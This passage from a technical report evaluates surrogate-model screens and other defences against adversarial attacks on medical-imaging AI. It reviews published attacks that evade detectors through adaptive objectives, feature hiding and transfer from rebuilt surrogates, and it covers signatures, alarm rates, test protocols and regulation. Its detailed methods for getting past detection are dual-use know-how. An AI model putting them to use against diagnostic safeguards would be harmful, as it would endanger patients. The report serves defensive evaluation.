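An adaptive attacker wants an altered image $\hat{x}$ that fools the diagnostic network while the surrogate still agrees with it. A single objective can express both aims:

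$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; L(\theta, \hat{x}, y) - \lambda\, d(\hat{x}), \qquad \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the network's loss, $d$ is the disagreement score, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm.

In the toy example from the first section, the surrogate $3x_1 + 4x_2 - x_3 - 2.4$ revealed the tampering because the attack on the network raised the surrogate's score. An attacker who knows about the surrogate looks for a change that lowers both scores. A budget of 0.02 is too small to fool both models, but at 0.03 the pixels (0.47, 0.38, 0.57) give −0.05 on the network and −0.04 on the surrogate, so both classify the diseased eye as healthy. Fooling the network alone takes a budget of about 0.007, and fooling both takes about 0.021. This surrogate therefore roughly triples the budget the attacker needs but does not prevent the attack.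 The other toy surrogate, which copied the network closely, raises the required budget by only 7%.

Fooling the network and evading the screen can conflict, since a step that fools the network may increase its disagreement with the surrogate. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* describes an attack that avoids this conflict by working on one aim at a time. The attack reduced the accuracy of four detection defences to 0%, and none of them detected any of the altered images.

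### Feldsar's adaptive test

Feldsar and colleagues attacked their own surrogate screen on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Their attacker had the network's weights and knew which kinds of surrogate the defender used, how the defender trained them and the target false-positive rate. The attacker did not have the finished surrogates or their training data, so it had to rebuild the surrogates using similar public images.

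The attack rewarded lower confidence by the network in the correct answer. For the label and distance rules, it also rewarded a smaller distance between the network's output and that of each rebuilt surrogate. For the confidence rule, it rewarded high confidence in the surrogates. The researchers then tested the altered images on the defender's real surrogates. The table compares the detection rates, in percent, with the averages for the 23 ordinary attacks.

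| Images | Rule | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Label | 91.4 | 74.3 |
| MNIST | Distance | 92.0 | 16.8 |
| MNIST | Confidence | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label | 75.5 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance | 87.9 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence | 82.3 | 72.3 |

The distance rule failed because its thresholds were too high, averaging 0.85 on MNIST and 0.71 on CIFAR-10 on a scale from 0 to 2. If a network gives two answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 and a surrogate gives them 0.30 and 0.70, the distance is 0.80, so a threshold of 0.85 lets the image through even though the models disagree about the answer. When Feldsar and colleagues applied the label rule to the images made to evade the distance rule, it caught 80.2% of them on MNIST and 78.2% on CIFAR-10. An attacker facing both rules would have kept searching, so those rates don't show how well the two rules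 would work together.

The confidence rule did best, but the attack may have been too weak to test it properly. On MNIST, the attack averaged 10,000 queries per image against this rule, compared with 51 without the screen. Such a round average suggests that the search usually reached a limit before it succeeded. The attack used particle swarm optimisation, which tries many candidate images and moves them towards the best ones found so far, without using gradients. Feldsar and colleagues chose it because some of their surrogates, such as decision trees, have no useful gradients. They acknowledge that a modified gradient attack could work on those models too.

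Evading the screen required more computation but only slightly more distortion. The average $\ell_2$ size of the changes to the images rose by 11% to 18% on MNIST and by 3% to 9% on CIFAR-10.

Feldsar and colleagues conclude that their detection rates did not drop significantly. That is fair for the confidence rule on digits, but the distance rule missed five out of six adaptive attacks on the same dataset. The test also used only 100 images per dataset, so each rate could be off by nearly 10 percentage points, and the confidence rule's lead over the label rule on CIFAR-10 is only three images. An attacker with the real surrogates would presumably do better, because the rebuilt ones used in the test were only approximations.

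### Adaptive attacks on medical defences

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, rebuilt five published medical defences and designed an attack for each. They kept the changes within the limits the original developers had used. The table shows accuracy in percent, which for the two detectors, MGM and GMM, covers detection as well as diagnosis.

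| Defence | How it works | Images | Unaltered | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Flags unusual features in the last hidden layer | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 90.4 | 4 |
| GMM | Does the same for each diagnosis, and adds adversarial training | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM | Same | Retinal OCT | 99 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| Ensemble | Averages several adversarially trained networks | Lung CT | 84.7 | 80.4 | 0 |
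| Denoiser | Builds a denoiser into the network | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 43.2 | 3 |
| RBF | Adds layers meant to respond less to small changes | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 50 | 22.9 |

Levy and colleagues attacked RBF networks that outline structures in images, and the overlap with the correct outline fell from 0.83 to 0.19 on brain MRI and from 0.78 to 0.22 on skin photographs. The MGM detector's AUC was 0.969 against the original attack and 0 against the adaptive one, which means it gave every altered X-ray a lower suspicion score than every clean one.

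None of the five used a second model as a screen. The ensemble came closest, but it averaged its networks' predictions without checking whether they disagreed. Levy and colleagues attacked it by computing a change to the scan for each network and averaging the changes. Even a one-step version reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0%. Since the average diagnosis was wrong on every scan, many of the networks were probably wrong together, and a rule that flags disagreement could have missed those attacks. The study doesn't report each network's predictions, which would settle this.

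The result for the denoiser shows the risk of relying on secrecy. Its developers had claimed protection only against attackers with limited knowledge, so Levy and colleagues did not use its weights. Instead, they trained several networks of the same design to serve as the attacker's surrogates, and the transfer attack still cut accuracy to 3%. However, they selected their most effective altered X-rays before the final test, so a typical attempt might succeed less often.

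Levy and colleagues conclude that these defences provide no security. Their versions of the ensemble and RBF defences used different network designs from the originals, because the original designs performed poorly on the available images. The RBF and GMM defences also kept some accuracy, although less than guessing would achieve on a two-way diagnosis.

### Hiding from detectors that read features

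Kernel density and similar detectors were nearly perfect on medical images when the attacker ignored them. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, Yao, He and colleagues (2023) explain why ordinary attacks are so easy for these detectors to catch. Suppose an attack pushes a two-way network from "healthy" to "diseased". The loss responds to feature $z_i$ in the layer before the output as

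$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = (1-p_1)(w_{i0} - w_{i1})$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of disease and $w_{i0}$ and $w_{i1}$ are the weights linking the feature to "healthy" and "diseased". The weights are fixed and $1-p_1$ is always positive, so every step of the attack pushes the feature in the same direction. After many steps, the features end up far from those of any genuine scan.

The researchers then added a term to the attack that keeps the features of every layer close to those of genuine scans with the target diagnosis. The attacker had the diagnostic network's weights but knew nothing about the detector, and could change pixel values by at most 0.4% of their range. The table shows detection rates for PGD at a 10% false-positive rate, before and after adding the term.

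| Detector | Retinal | Chest X-ray | Brain CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 98.6 → 13.2 | 100 → 50.5 | 100 → 23.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Local dimensionality | 98.6 → 35.5 | 100 → 1.5 | 100 → 23.1 |
| SVM trained on features | 99.5 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 51.5 |
| Network trained on features | 100 → 8.2 | 100 → 0 | Not reported |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average, allowing for their normal spread. The attack still produced the chosen wrong diagnosis on 91% to 100% of the images.

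Attackers who lacked the weights and had to train substitute networks on the same data fooled the target network less often when they also hid the features from the detector. With perturbations limited to 1.6% of the pixel range, the share of retinal attacks that fooled a ResNet-50 fell from 83% to 68%. On chest X-rays it fell from 86% to 76%, and the kernel density detector's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.926 to 0.894. The need to evade the detector as well as fool the network therefore protects some patients, at least when the attacker lacks the weights.

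Feldsar's CIFAR-10 surrogates would probably be vulnerable to this kind of attack too, because they take the diagnostic network's activations as input. A surrogate that takes the scan itself as input avoids this problem, because the attacker also has to manipulate features that the diagnostic network does not contain.

### Medical Aegis

In *Medical Aegis*, Yao and colleagues propose a defence against this kind of attack. They measured how far an attack could move a network's features and found that the early layers were much harder to disturb than the later ones. An attack on retinal photographs could raise the average activation by 481% just before the output, but by only 7% in the first layer they examined. Compressing the photographs as JPEG files at quality 70 cut the 481% increase to 54%.

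The defence compresses each image before passing it to the network and its multi-layer detector. The detector has a separate version for each diagnosis. During training, the detector is exposed to attacks designed to make it accept altered images, and it learns from the ones that succeed.

Yao and colleagues tested the defence on retinal photographs and chest X-rays with two network designs. The strongest attacker knew every parameter of the network and the detector, worked around the compression, and could change each pixel by up to 6% of its range. Against this attacker, the detector alone had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93, and adding compression raised it to at least 0.987.

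This is the strongest result against an adaptive attacker on medical images in these studies, but it comes from the defence's developers. The full system also did worse than the detector alone against an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on retinal photographs with ResNet-50, with an AUC of 0.923 compared with 0.977. Yao and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to adaptive attacks.

A version that used only a late layer failed against the attacker with full knowledge, with an AUC of 0.42, while one that used only an early layer reached 0.999. A vendor building a surrogate on the network's activations should therefore probably take them from the early layers, which Almalik and colleagues also found harder to disturb.

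### Combining weak detectors

Researchers outside medicine have broken detectors in this way since at least 2017. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that adversarial examples do not inherently have the properties those methods relied on. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported defeating MagNet with only slightly larger changes to the image. MagNet later caught every ordinary attack on one of Feldsar's digit networks, so a perfect score against ordinary attacks is weak evidence that a detector will stop an adaptive attacker.

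*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak detectors could cover for one another against an attacker who knew everything about the defence. Its results on feature squeezing are the most relevant to surrogates, because that method also flags images using the L1 distance between outputs. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced a successful adversarial example for every image attacked. It also made the outputs agree more closely than they do on clean images, with an average disagreement score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

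He and colleagues also attacked a group of digit classifiers consisting of a generalist and 20 specialists, each trained to tell apart a different subset of digits. To produce a chosen wrong answer with no disagreement, the attacker had to fool the generalist and the ten specialists covering that answer. The attack succeeded on every image, with changes 81% larger than for a single classifier. Some of that increase was probably because the attacker had to force a particular digit.

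They also combined three unrelated detectors on CIFAR-10 and flagged an image if any of them did. The average change needed to evade all three was 0.18 in $\ell_2$ distance, compared with 0.11 to fool a network with no detector, and was still imperceptible. One reason the combination didn't help more is that attacks transfer between detectors. A detector based on kernel density missed more than 90% of the images made to evade either of the other two. Only about a fifth of the images made to evade kernel density also evaded the others, so the benefit depends on which detectors are combined.

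### What a robust detector would imply

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that the difficulty of detecting an attack is closely linked to the difficulty of classifying the altered image correctly. The proof treats a detector as a classifier that may also reject an image. A surrogate screen that reports a diagnosis only when the models agree fits this description. Such a detector is robust on an image at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within $\epsilon$.

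Anyone with this detector could build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and an attacker has changed a scan by up to 0.01. If the detector accepts the altered scan, the classifier returns the detector's answer. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 0.01 of the altered scan for one that the detector accepts. The original scan is one such image. Any image the search finds is within 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 of the original, so the detector's answer for it must be correct.

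The proof gives a way to judge claims about detectors, but it doesn't give a hospital a usable classifier, because the search could take an impractical amount of computation. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes for which the best existing classifier had 30% accuracy. The most likely explanation is that most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks.

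The same check shows that Feldsar's perfect scores on strong PGD attacks can be weak evidence of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the combined label and confidence rule had a false-positive rate of 4.7%, and the network misclassified 5.5% of clean images. If the rule caught every possible adversarial change of up to 0.2, there would have to be a classifier that is right on about 90% of images at a budget of 0.1. The best classifier Tramèr tested was right on 44% at about half that budget. Feldsar and colleagues' own adaptive test shows that the screen misses some attacks, and they never claimed that it would stop them all.

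Medical Aegis reports an AUC of 0.987, which guarantees that at some threshold the rates of missed attacks and false alarms add up to no more than about 16%. If this held for all attacks, it would imply a classifier with up to 84% accuracy, minus the network's ordinary error rate, against changes of 3% of the pixel range. Ordinary medical networks fail against changes a tenth as large. The claim isn't absurd, because a two-way diagnosis is easier than a ten-way one, but an independent team should try to break the defence before a hospital relies on it.

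Tramèr's proof does not rule out robust detectors. It also works in reverse, since a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ could be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$, again with an impractical search. The proof does not cover attackers who cannot find the images that evade a screen, so a screen that fails in the worst case could still stop a dishonest clinic with limited skills. It also does not apply to visible patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not behave like a distance.

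### Fidelity, difference and leaks

A surrogate that copies the diagnostic network closely raises few false alarms, but a single change is likely to fool both. A simple calculation shows how much protection difference can buy. Suppose both models are roughly linear near an image, with gradients of equal length, and the attacker has to shift both scores by the same amount. If the cosine between the gradients is $c$, the $\ell_2$ size of the smallest change grows by a factor of

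$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

compared with fooling the network alone. With a cosine of 0.9, the attacker needs a change only 3% larger. With unrelated gradients, where the cosine is 0, it has to be 41% larger.

The factor would be even higher if the two models' gradients pointed in opposite directions, but that can't happen everywhere if both models are accurate. A change that really makes a lung look more diseased should raise both disease scores. If it raised one and lowered the other, the models would disagree about real patients.

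An attacker could also steal a faithful surrogate. The diagnostic network may be sealed inside a vendor's device while the surrogate sits on a hospital server, like the imaging server that hackers took over in September 2026. Stealing the surrogate would give the attacker white-box access to it and a strong starting point for attacking the diagnostic network. An outsider limited to a few thousand queries would struggle to build as good a copy of the network.

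With only two diagnoses, a stolen surrogate can make the label rule useless against successful attacks. Suppose the attacker prepares 100 altered scans that all fool the surrogate, and 60 of them also fool the diagnostic network. The rule flags only the other 40, which the network diagnosed correctly. Those flags could alert the hospital to tampering, but the rule misses all 60 attacks that changed a diagnosis. More of the 100 are likely to succeed if the surrogate closely matches the network.

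### Can the defender keep an advantage?

The defender could keep the surrogate secret. Feldsar's attacker lacked the real surrogates, and the label and confidence rules still caught 69% to 89% of the attacks. But Levy's attack on the denoiser succeeded without the weights. Secrecy is also harder to maintain in a hospital than in an experiment, because an employee who sees which scans are sent for review can learn from each result. Feldsar and colleagues assume that an attacker can't query the detector. The hospital could retrain the surrogate regularly to make what an attacker learns less useful.

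A defender could also train several surrogates and pick one at random for each scan. Suppose there are five and each disagrees with the network on 4% of clean scans. Picking one at random keeps the false-positive rate at 4%, while flagging a scan when any of the five disagrees could raise it to as much as 20%. But an altered scan that fools the network and three of the five surrogates would pass the random check 60% of the time, whereas checking all five would always catch it. A 60% chance may be enough for an attacker who can submit many insurance claims. None of these adaptive tests chose surrogates at random, and Tramèr warns that defences based on randomness are notoriously hard to evaluate.

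The defender could also use many surrogates that differ on purpose. *ATHENA* (2020) takes this approach with classifiers trained on differently transformed images. It finds that two or three transformations are unlikely to work against every attacker, but argues that a larger and more varied set can compensate for individual weaknesses. In the linear calculation, fooling $n$ models whose gradients all have a cosine of $c$ with one another multiplies the size of the change by

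$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}}$$

However many models the defender adds, the changes needed to fool them all never have to be more than $1/\sqrt{c}$ times as large as those needed to fool one, where $c$ is the cosine between the models' gradients. With a cosine of 0.2, the limit is 2.2. Results from He and colleagues are consistent with this. Fooling 11 models with unrelated gradients should take changes 3.3 times as large, but their attack on the generalist and ten specialists needed changes only 1.8 times as large.

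Medical images leave the attacker a lot of room to make larger changes. Yao and colleagues found that attacks could fool a chest X-ray network at least 95% of the time with changes of about 0.2% of the pixel range, while attacks on CIFAR-10 needed about 3%. Bortsova and colleagues considered changes of up to 1% subtle, which is five times what the X-ray attack needs. To push the attack past that limit, a group of surrogates would need more than two dozen members and an average cosine below about 0.04, and each member would add false alarms. Real networks are not linear, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a surrogate that forces attackers to make somewhat larger changes would be less useful on X-rays than on the photographs used in most tests.

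A more promising option may be to train the surrogate against adaptive attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains detectors this way, as a game in which the attacker changes the image to increase the detector's loss and the defender adjusts the detector to reduce it. The detector in Medical Aegis learned in a similar way. A hospital could try this with a surrogate, although it would need another surrogate to supply the sealed device's gradients. The training could also cause more false alarms, since it tends to make a model less accurate on clean images.

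## What would its alarms mean in a hospital, and how should it be tested?

Even a good screen would raise mostly false alarms in a hospital, because attacks are rare and clean scans are common. Suppose a hospital reads 1,000 scans a day and someone has altered one scan in 10,000, or about one every ten days. No such rates are available for a surrogate on medical images, so this example uses the 94.8% detection rate and 3.0% false-positive rate that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska reported for added noise. If $\pi$ is the share of scans that someone has altered, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-positive rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

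$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.948}{0.0001 \times 0.948 + 0.9999 \times 0.03} = 0.00315$$

The hospital would get about 30 false alarms a day and a true one every ten or eleven days, so only one alarm in 317 would be real. The table shows how this changes with the false-positive rate and the attack rate.

| Scans altered | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
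|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30 | 0.09 | 1 in 317 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.09 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 0.95 | 1 in 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.95 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 30 | 9.5 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 1 | 9.5 | 9 in 10 |

The rows at 0.1% are optimistic, because a stricter threshold would also catch fewer attacks. If detection fell by half, one alarm in 22 would be real at the lowest attack rate, but more than half of the attacks would be missed. The attack rates are invented. No attack on a clinical system is known, so the true rate in most hospitals may be close to zero, in which case almost every alarm would be false.

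Counting alarms by sender makes them more informative, since a fraudster would probably alter more than one image. Suppose a clinic sends an insurer 200 photographs. At a false-positive rate of 3%, the insurer should expect about 6 false alarms and would rarely see more than 12. If the clinic had altered 20 of the photographs, the insurer would see about 24 alarms, enough to justify an investigation even though no single alarm would prove much.

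### Disagreement without an attack

A cluster of alarms can also have an innocent cause, such as a new scanner. Suppose the two models disagree on 3% of scans from a hospital's old scanner but on 10% of scans from a new one, which takes 400 of the day's 1,000 scans. Alarms would rise from 30 a day to 58 without any attack. A limited search found no study that measured this effect for a surrogate screen. The nearest evidence is from the brain-scan study by Fang and colleagues, where agreement varied with the patient and the rotation of the image.

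The models may also have learned from doctors who disagree. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, cite earlier work showing that models trained for the same task on different collections of X-rays vary in how much they agree. One large public collection, CheXpert, labels some findings as "uncertain". If a vendor trained its model to count those as disease and a hospital trained an independent surrogate to count them as healthy, the two models would disagree on many borderline X-rays. A surrogate trained on the answers of the vendor's model would avoid this problem.

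A radiologist can't always settle which model is right. Ghamizi and colleagues cite an error rate of 3% to 4% for radiologists in daily practice, and 32% in a retrospective review of abnormal chest X-rays. In the example hospital, a flagged scan could therefore be far more likely to be misread by the radiologist checking it than to be an attack.

An alarm can be useful even when nobody has attacked the system. In Fang and colleagues' study, the device was wrong in about a third of the cases where at least one of the five independent models disagreed with it. An alarm from such models is much more likely to reveal an ordinary mistake than an attack. A surrogate that imitates the network would reveal fewer of these mistakes. A sudden rise in alarms from one scanner could also prompt staff to check whether the network still works properly on that scanner's images.

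Staff could deal first with the disagreements that matter most to patients. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that confusing two diseases with the same treatment does less harm than confusing two that need different treatments. A screen could rank its alarms by potential harm, although an attacker who knew the ranking might aim for low-ranked errors.

### What should follow an alarm?

The simplest response to an alarm is to send the scan to a radiologist. If each flagged scan takes five extra minutes, 30 alarms a day would take two and a half hours. Alarms add less work where a radiologist already reads every scan, since they then only warn the radiologist not to rely on the network. A radiologist can give a diagnosis but usually can't tell whether someone has altered the image.

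Software could also retrieve the scan again from the archive and compare it with the file that the network received. This would take a few seconds and some bandwidth. A difference would show that the file had changed on the way. A match would be less informative, because an intruder may have altered the archived copy. If the scanner still holds the original, the software could compare the file with that instead.

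The hospital could withhold the network's result until someone has checked the scan. This protects patients from a wrong result, but at 30 false alarms a day it also withholds a result that may be right from 30 patients. If the network moves urgent scans to the front of the queue, the delay could harm someone with a brain bleed. Moving every flagged scan to the front would avoid that, but a patient who wanted faster treatment could then benefit from setting off an alarm.

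An attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose to slow a department down. Researchers have paid little attention to such attacks. In their review of security research on healthcare AI, Chang and colleagues found that 43.8% of studies concerned adversarial examples and only 8.2% the availability of AI systems.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) proposes that hospitals use a method from radiotherapy to plan for AI failures. Staff map each step of the workflow, estimate how likely it is to fail and how much harm would follow, and trace each bad outcome back to its possible causes. They then concentrate their checks on the largest risks. With a surrogate screen, for example, a sick patient could go home untreated because the screen missed an attack, or because staff dismissed a true alarm after hundreds of false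 ones. If staff dismissed half of the true alarms, a screen that detected 94.8% of attacks would protect patients from only 47.4% of them.

### Protecting the file instead of checking the diagnosis

After breaking five medical defences, Levy and colleagues advised hospitals to focus on securing their imaging networks instead of detecting adversarial examples. They also recommended digital signatures, which reveal a change to a file whether or not the change would fool a diagnostic network.

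The scanner first passes the file $x$ through a hash function $H$, which reduces it to a short code, $m = H(x)$. It then encrypts the code with a private key that only the scanner holds, which gives the signature $s$. Before analysing the scan, the diagnostic software decrypts the signature with a matching public key and computes the hash of the file it has received, $\hat{x}$. It accepts the file only if the two codes match:

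$$\mathrm{Decrypt}_{\text{public}}(s) = H(\hat{x})$$

The toy image from the first section had pixels of 50%, 40% and 60%. A toy hash could multiply each number by its position, add the results and take the remainder after division by 29. The sum is 50 + 80 + 180 = 310, so the hash is 20. If the private key is 7, the scanner raises 20 to the power 7 and takes the remainder after division by 33, which gives a signature of 26. The diagnostic software raises 26 to the power of the public key, 3, and takes the remainder after division by 33, which gives 20 and matches the hash. The attack changed the pixels to 48%, 42% and 58%, which have a hash of 16, so the software rejects the altered image. An attacker could easily forge a signature with numbers this small, but real hashes and keys are long enough to make forgery impractical.

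Unlike a disagreement score, a signature check has no threshold to tune, and it should almost never reject an untouched file. But if the archive makes a harmless change, such as compressing a scan or removing the patient's name, the signature may no longer match, and the archive has to sign the new version. Every machine that can sign files holds a key that an intruder could steal.

Levy and colleagues note that the DICOM format already has a field for signatures and that some scanners can create them. A hospital with older scanners that can't sign files may have to accept unsigned ones. An attacker could then delete the signature from an altered scan, and the software would treat it like any other unsigned file.

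The table compares the kinds of tampering that a signature check and a surrogate screen could catch.

| Tampering | Signature check | Surrogate screen |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial change to a signed file | Detects it | May detect it |
| Forged tumour added to a signed file | Detects it | Probably misses it |
| Adversarial change made before signing | Misses it | May detect it |
| Printed pattern fixed to the camera lens | Misses it | May detect it |
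| Adversarial change signed with a stolen key | Misses it | May detect it |
| Diagnosis altered after both checks | Misses it | Misses it |

Levy and colleagues say that signatures can guarantee that nobody has tampered with an image, but only from the moment the scanner signs the file. Many of the fraud schemes that Finlayson and colleagues imagined involve a dishonest clinic, which controls the camera and could alter an image before signing it. Chang and colleagues write that patients increasingly supply their own data through telemedicine. Signatures therefore offer the most protection against outsiders who break into a hospital's network. A surrogate may be more useful to an insurer or telemedicine company that receives images from people it can't fully trust.

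Levy and colleagues describe imaging archives as closed systems, which hospitals can protect by encrypting network traffic and installing updates. In practice, these archives are often less closed. The same paper cites a report that a billion medical images were exposed in 2020, and Chang and colleagues note that many hospitals still use outdated systems such as Windows XP. Securing the archive also helps against ransomware and stolen records, so a hospital benefits even if nobody attempts an adversarial attack.

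Limiting queries makes it harder to find an adversarial example by trial and error. A daily limit on total queries would do little against an insider, who can spread the attack's queries over ordinary work. A limit on nearly identical scans might work better, because an attack that needs 1,000 attempts would submit 1,000 slightly different versions of the same scan. Neither limit would stop a transfer attack prepared entirely on the attacker's own surrogate. A limited search found no tests of query limits on medical networks.

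### A test protocol

Existing tests of medical networks are too narrow to show how a screen would perform in a hospital. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray networks. Every study used a single collection of X-rays, nine tested only one network design, and only five included an attacker with less than full access. In their own experiments, they found that conclusions about robustness differed significantly from one collection to another.

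A test should start with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, what they know and how much they can change. Mercolli and colleagues argue that nobody can make a meaningful claim about a model's robustness without one. They want vendors to document the threat model and test results so hospitals can plan their own quality checks.

The testers then need clean scans from several hospitals. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises that one site is generally not enough to validate an AI device and that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also asks for separate results for different patient groups, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group. For a surrogate screen, the testers should include scans that the network misreads and report the false-positive rate for each site,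 scanner and major patient group.

Low false-positive rates take many scans to confirm. If a screen raises no alarms on $n$ clean scans, testers can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. They would need about 3,000 clean scans without an alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A test on 624 scans, the number of chest X-rays in Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's most demanding test, could at best show that the rate is below about 0.5%.

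Next, the testers should attack the diagnostic network using its own weights, and then with attacks built on surrogates trained on other hospitals' images. Some attacks should change each pixel by no more than 1% of the pixel range, the limit that Bortsova and colleagues used. Some should continue after the diagnosis changes, until the network gives the wrong answer a high probability.

The results should count failed attacks separately. Suppose the testers alter 1,000 scans and 600 of them fool the network. The screen flags 480 of those 600, along with 40 of the 400 failed attempts. Its detection rate is 80% for successful attacks but 52% for all altered scans, and 12% of the attempts produce a wrong diagnosis without an alarm. A study that reports only one of these figures can mislead readers.

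Testers should run two versions of the adaptive attacks. In one, the defender's surrogate is secret and the attacker has to rebuild it, as in Feldsar and colleagues' test. In the other, the attacker has the leaked surrogate's weights, the alarm threshold and the diagnostic network's weights. The difference between the results would show how much the defence depends on secrecy. Testers should also increase the size of the changes until the attacks succeed, to measure how much harder the surrogate makes the attacker's task.

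Levy and colleagues recommend that researchers attack their own defences. When part of a detector produced unstable gradients, they replaced it with a simpler formula, attacked the simplified version, and found that the altered images also fooled the original detector. Testers could attack a similar stand-in when a surrogate, such as a decision tree, has no useful gradients. Levy and colleagues also advise repeating a failed attack from new random starting points.

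The testers should set the threshold on one group of clean scans and report detection on new scans at fixed false-positive rates, such as 0.1% and 1%. Levy and colleagues ran one detector at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean scans, which would mean 50 false alarms a day in the example hospital. Testing added noise as an alternative, on the same scans and at the same false-positive rates, would show whether a surrogate is worth the extra work. The hospital could then run the screen for several weeks without acting on its alarms, to see how many it would have to handle.

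### The rules in late 2026

Neither American nor European law specifically requires a surrogate screen. Since March 2023, American law has required vendors applying to sell most internet-connected medical devices with software to show that they meet cybersecurity requirements. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), nonbinding final guidance issued in February, explains how vendors can do this. One of its security objectives, including for devices that contain AI, is authenticity, which includes integrity. Digital signatures directly support that objective, and a surrogate could provide some protection against altered files that carry a valid signature.

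The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices deals with adversarial examples more directly. It lists "model evasion", which includes inputs crafted to deceive a model, among the threats to these devices, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A search of later news found no final version.

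Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, vendors must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The law firm Taylor Wessing says most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale. Some low-risk devices that vendors can certify themselves may fall outside the rules.

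These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. Lawmakers postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the necessary technical standards were not ready. The amendments were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The requirements could still change before they take effect. Taylor Wessing notes that a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the EU's medical device laws the main rules for these products and limit how much of the AI Act applies to them.
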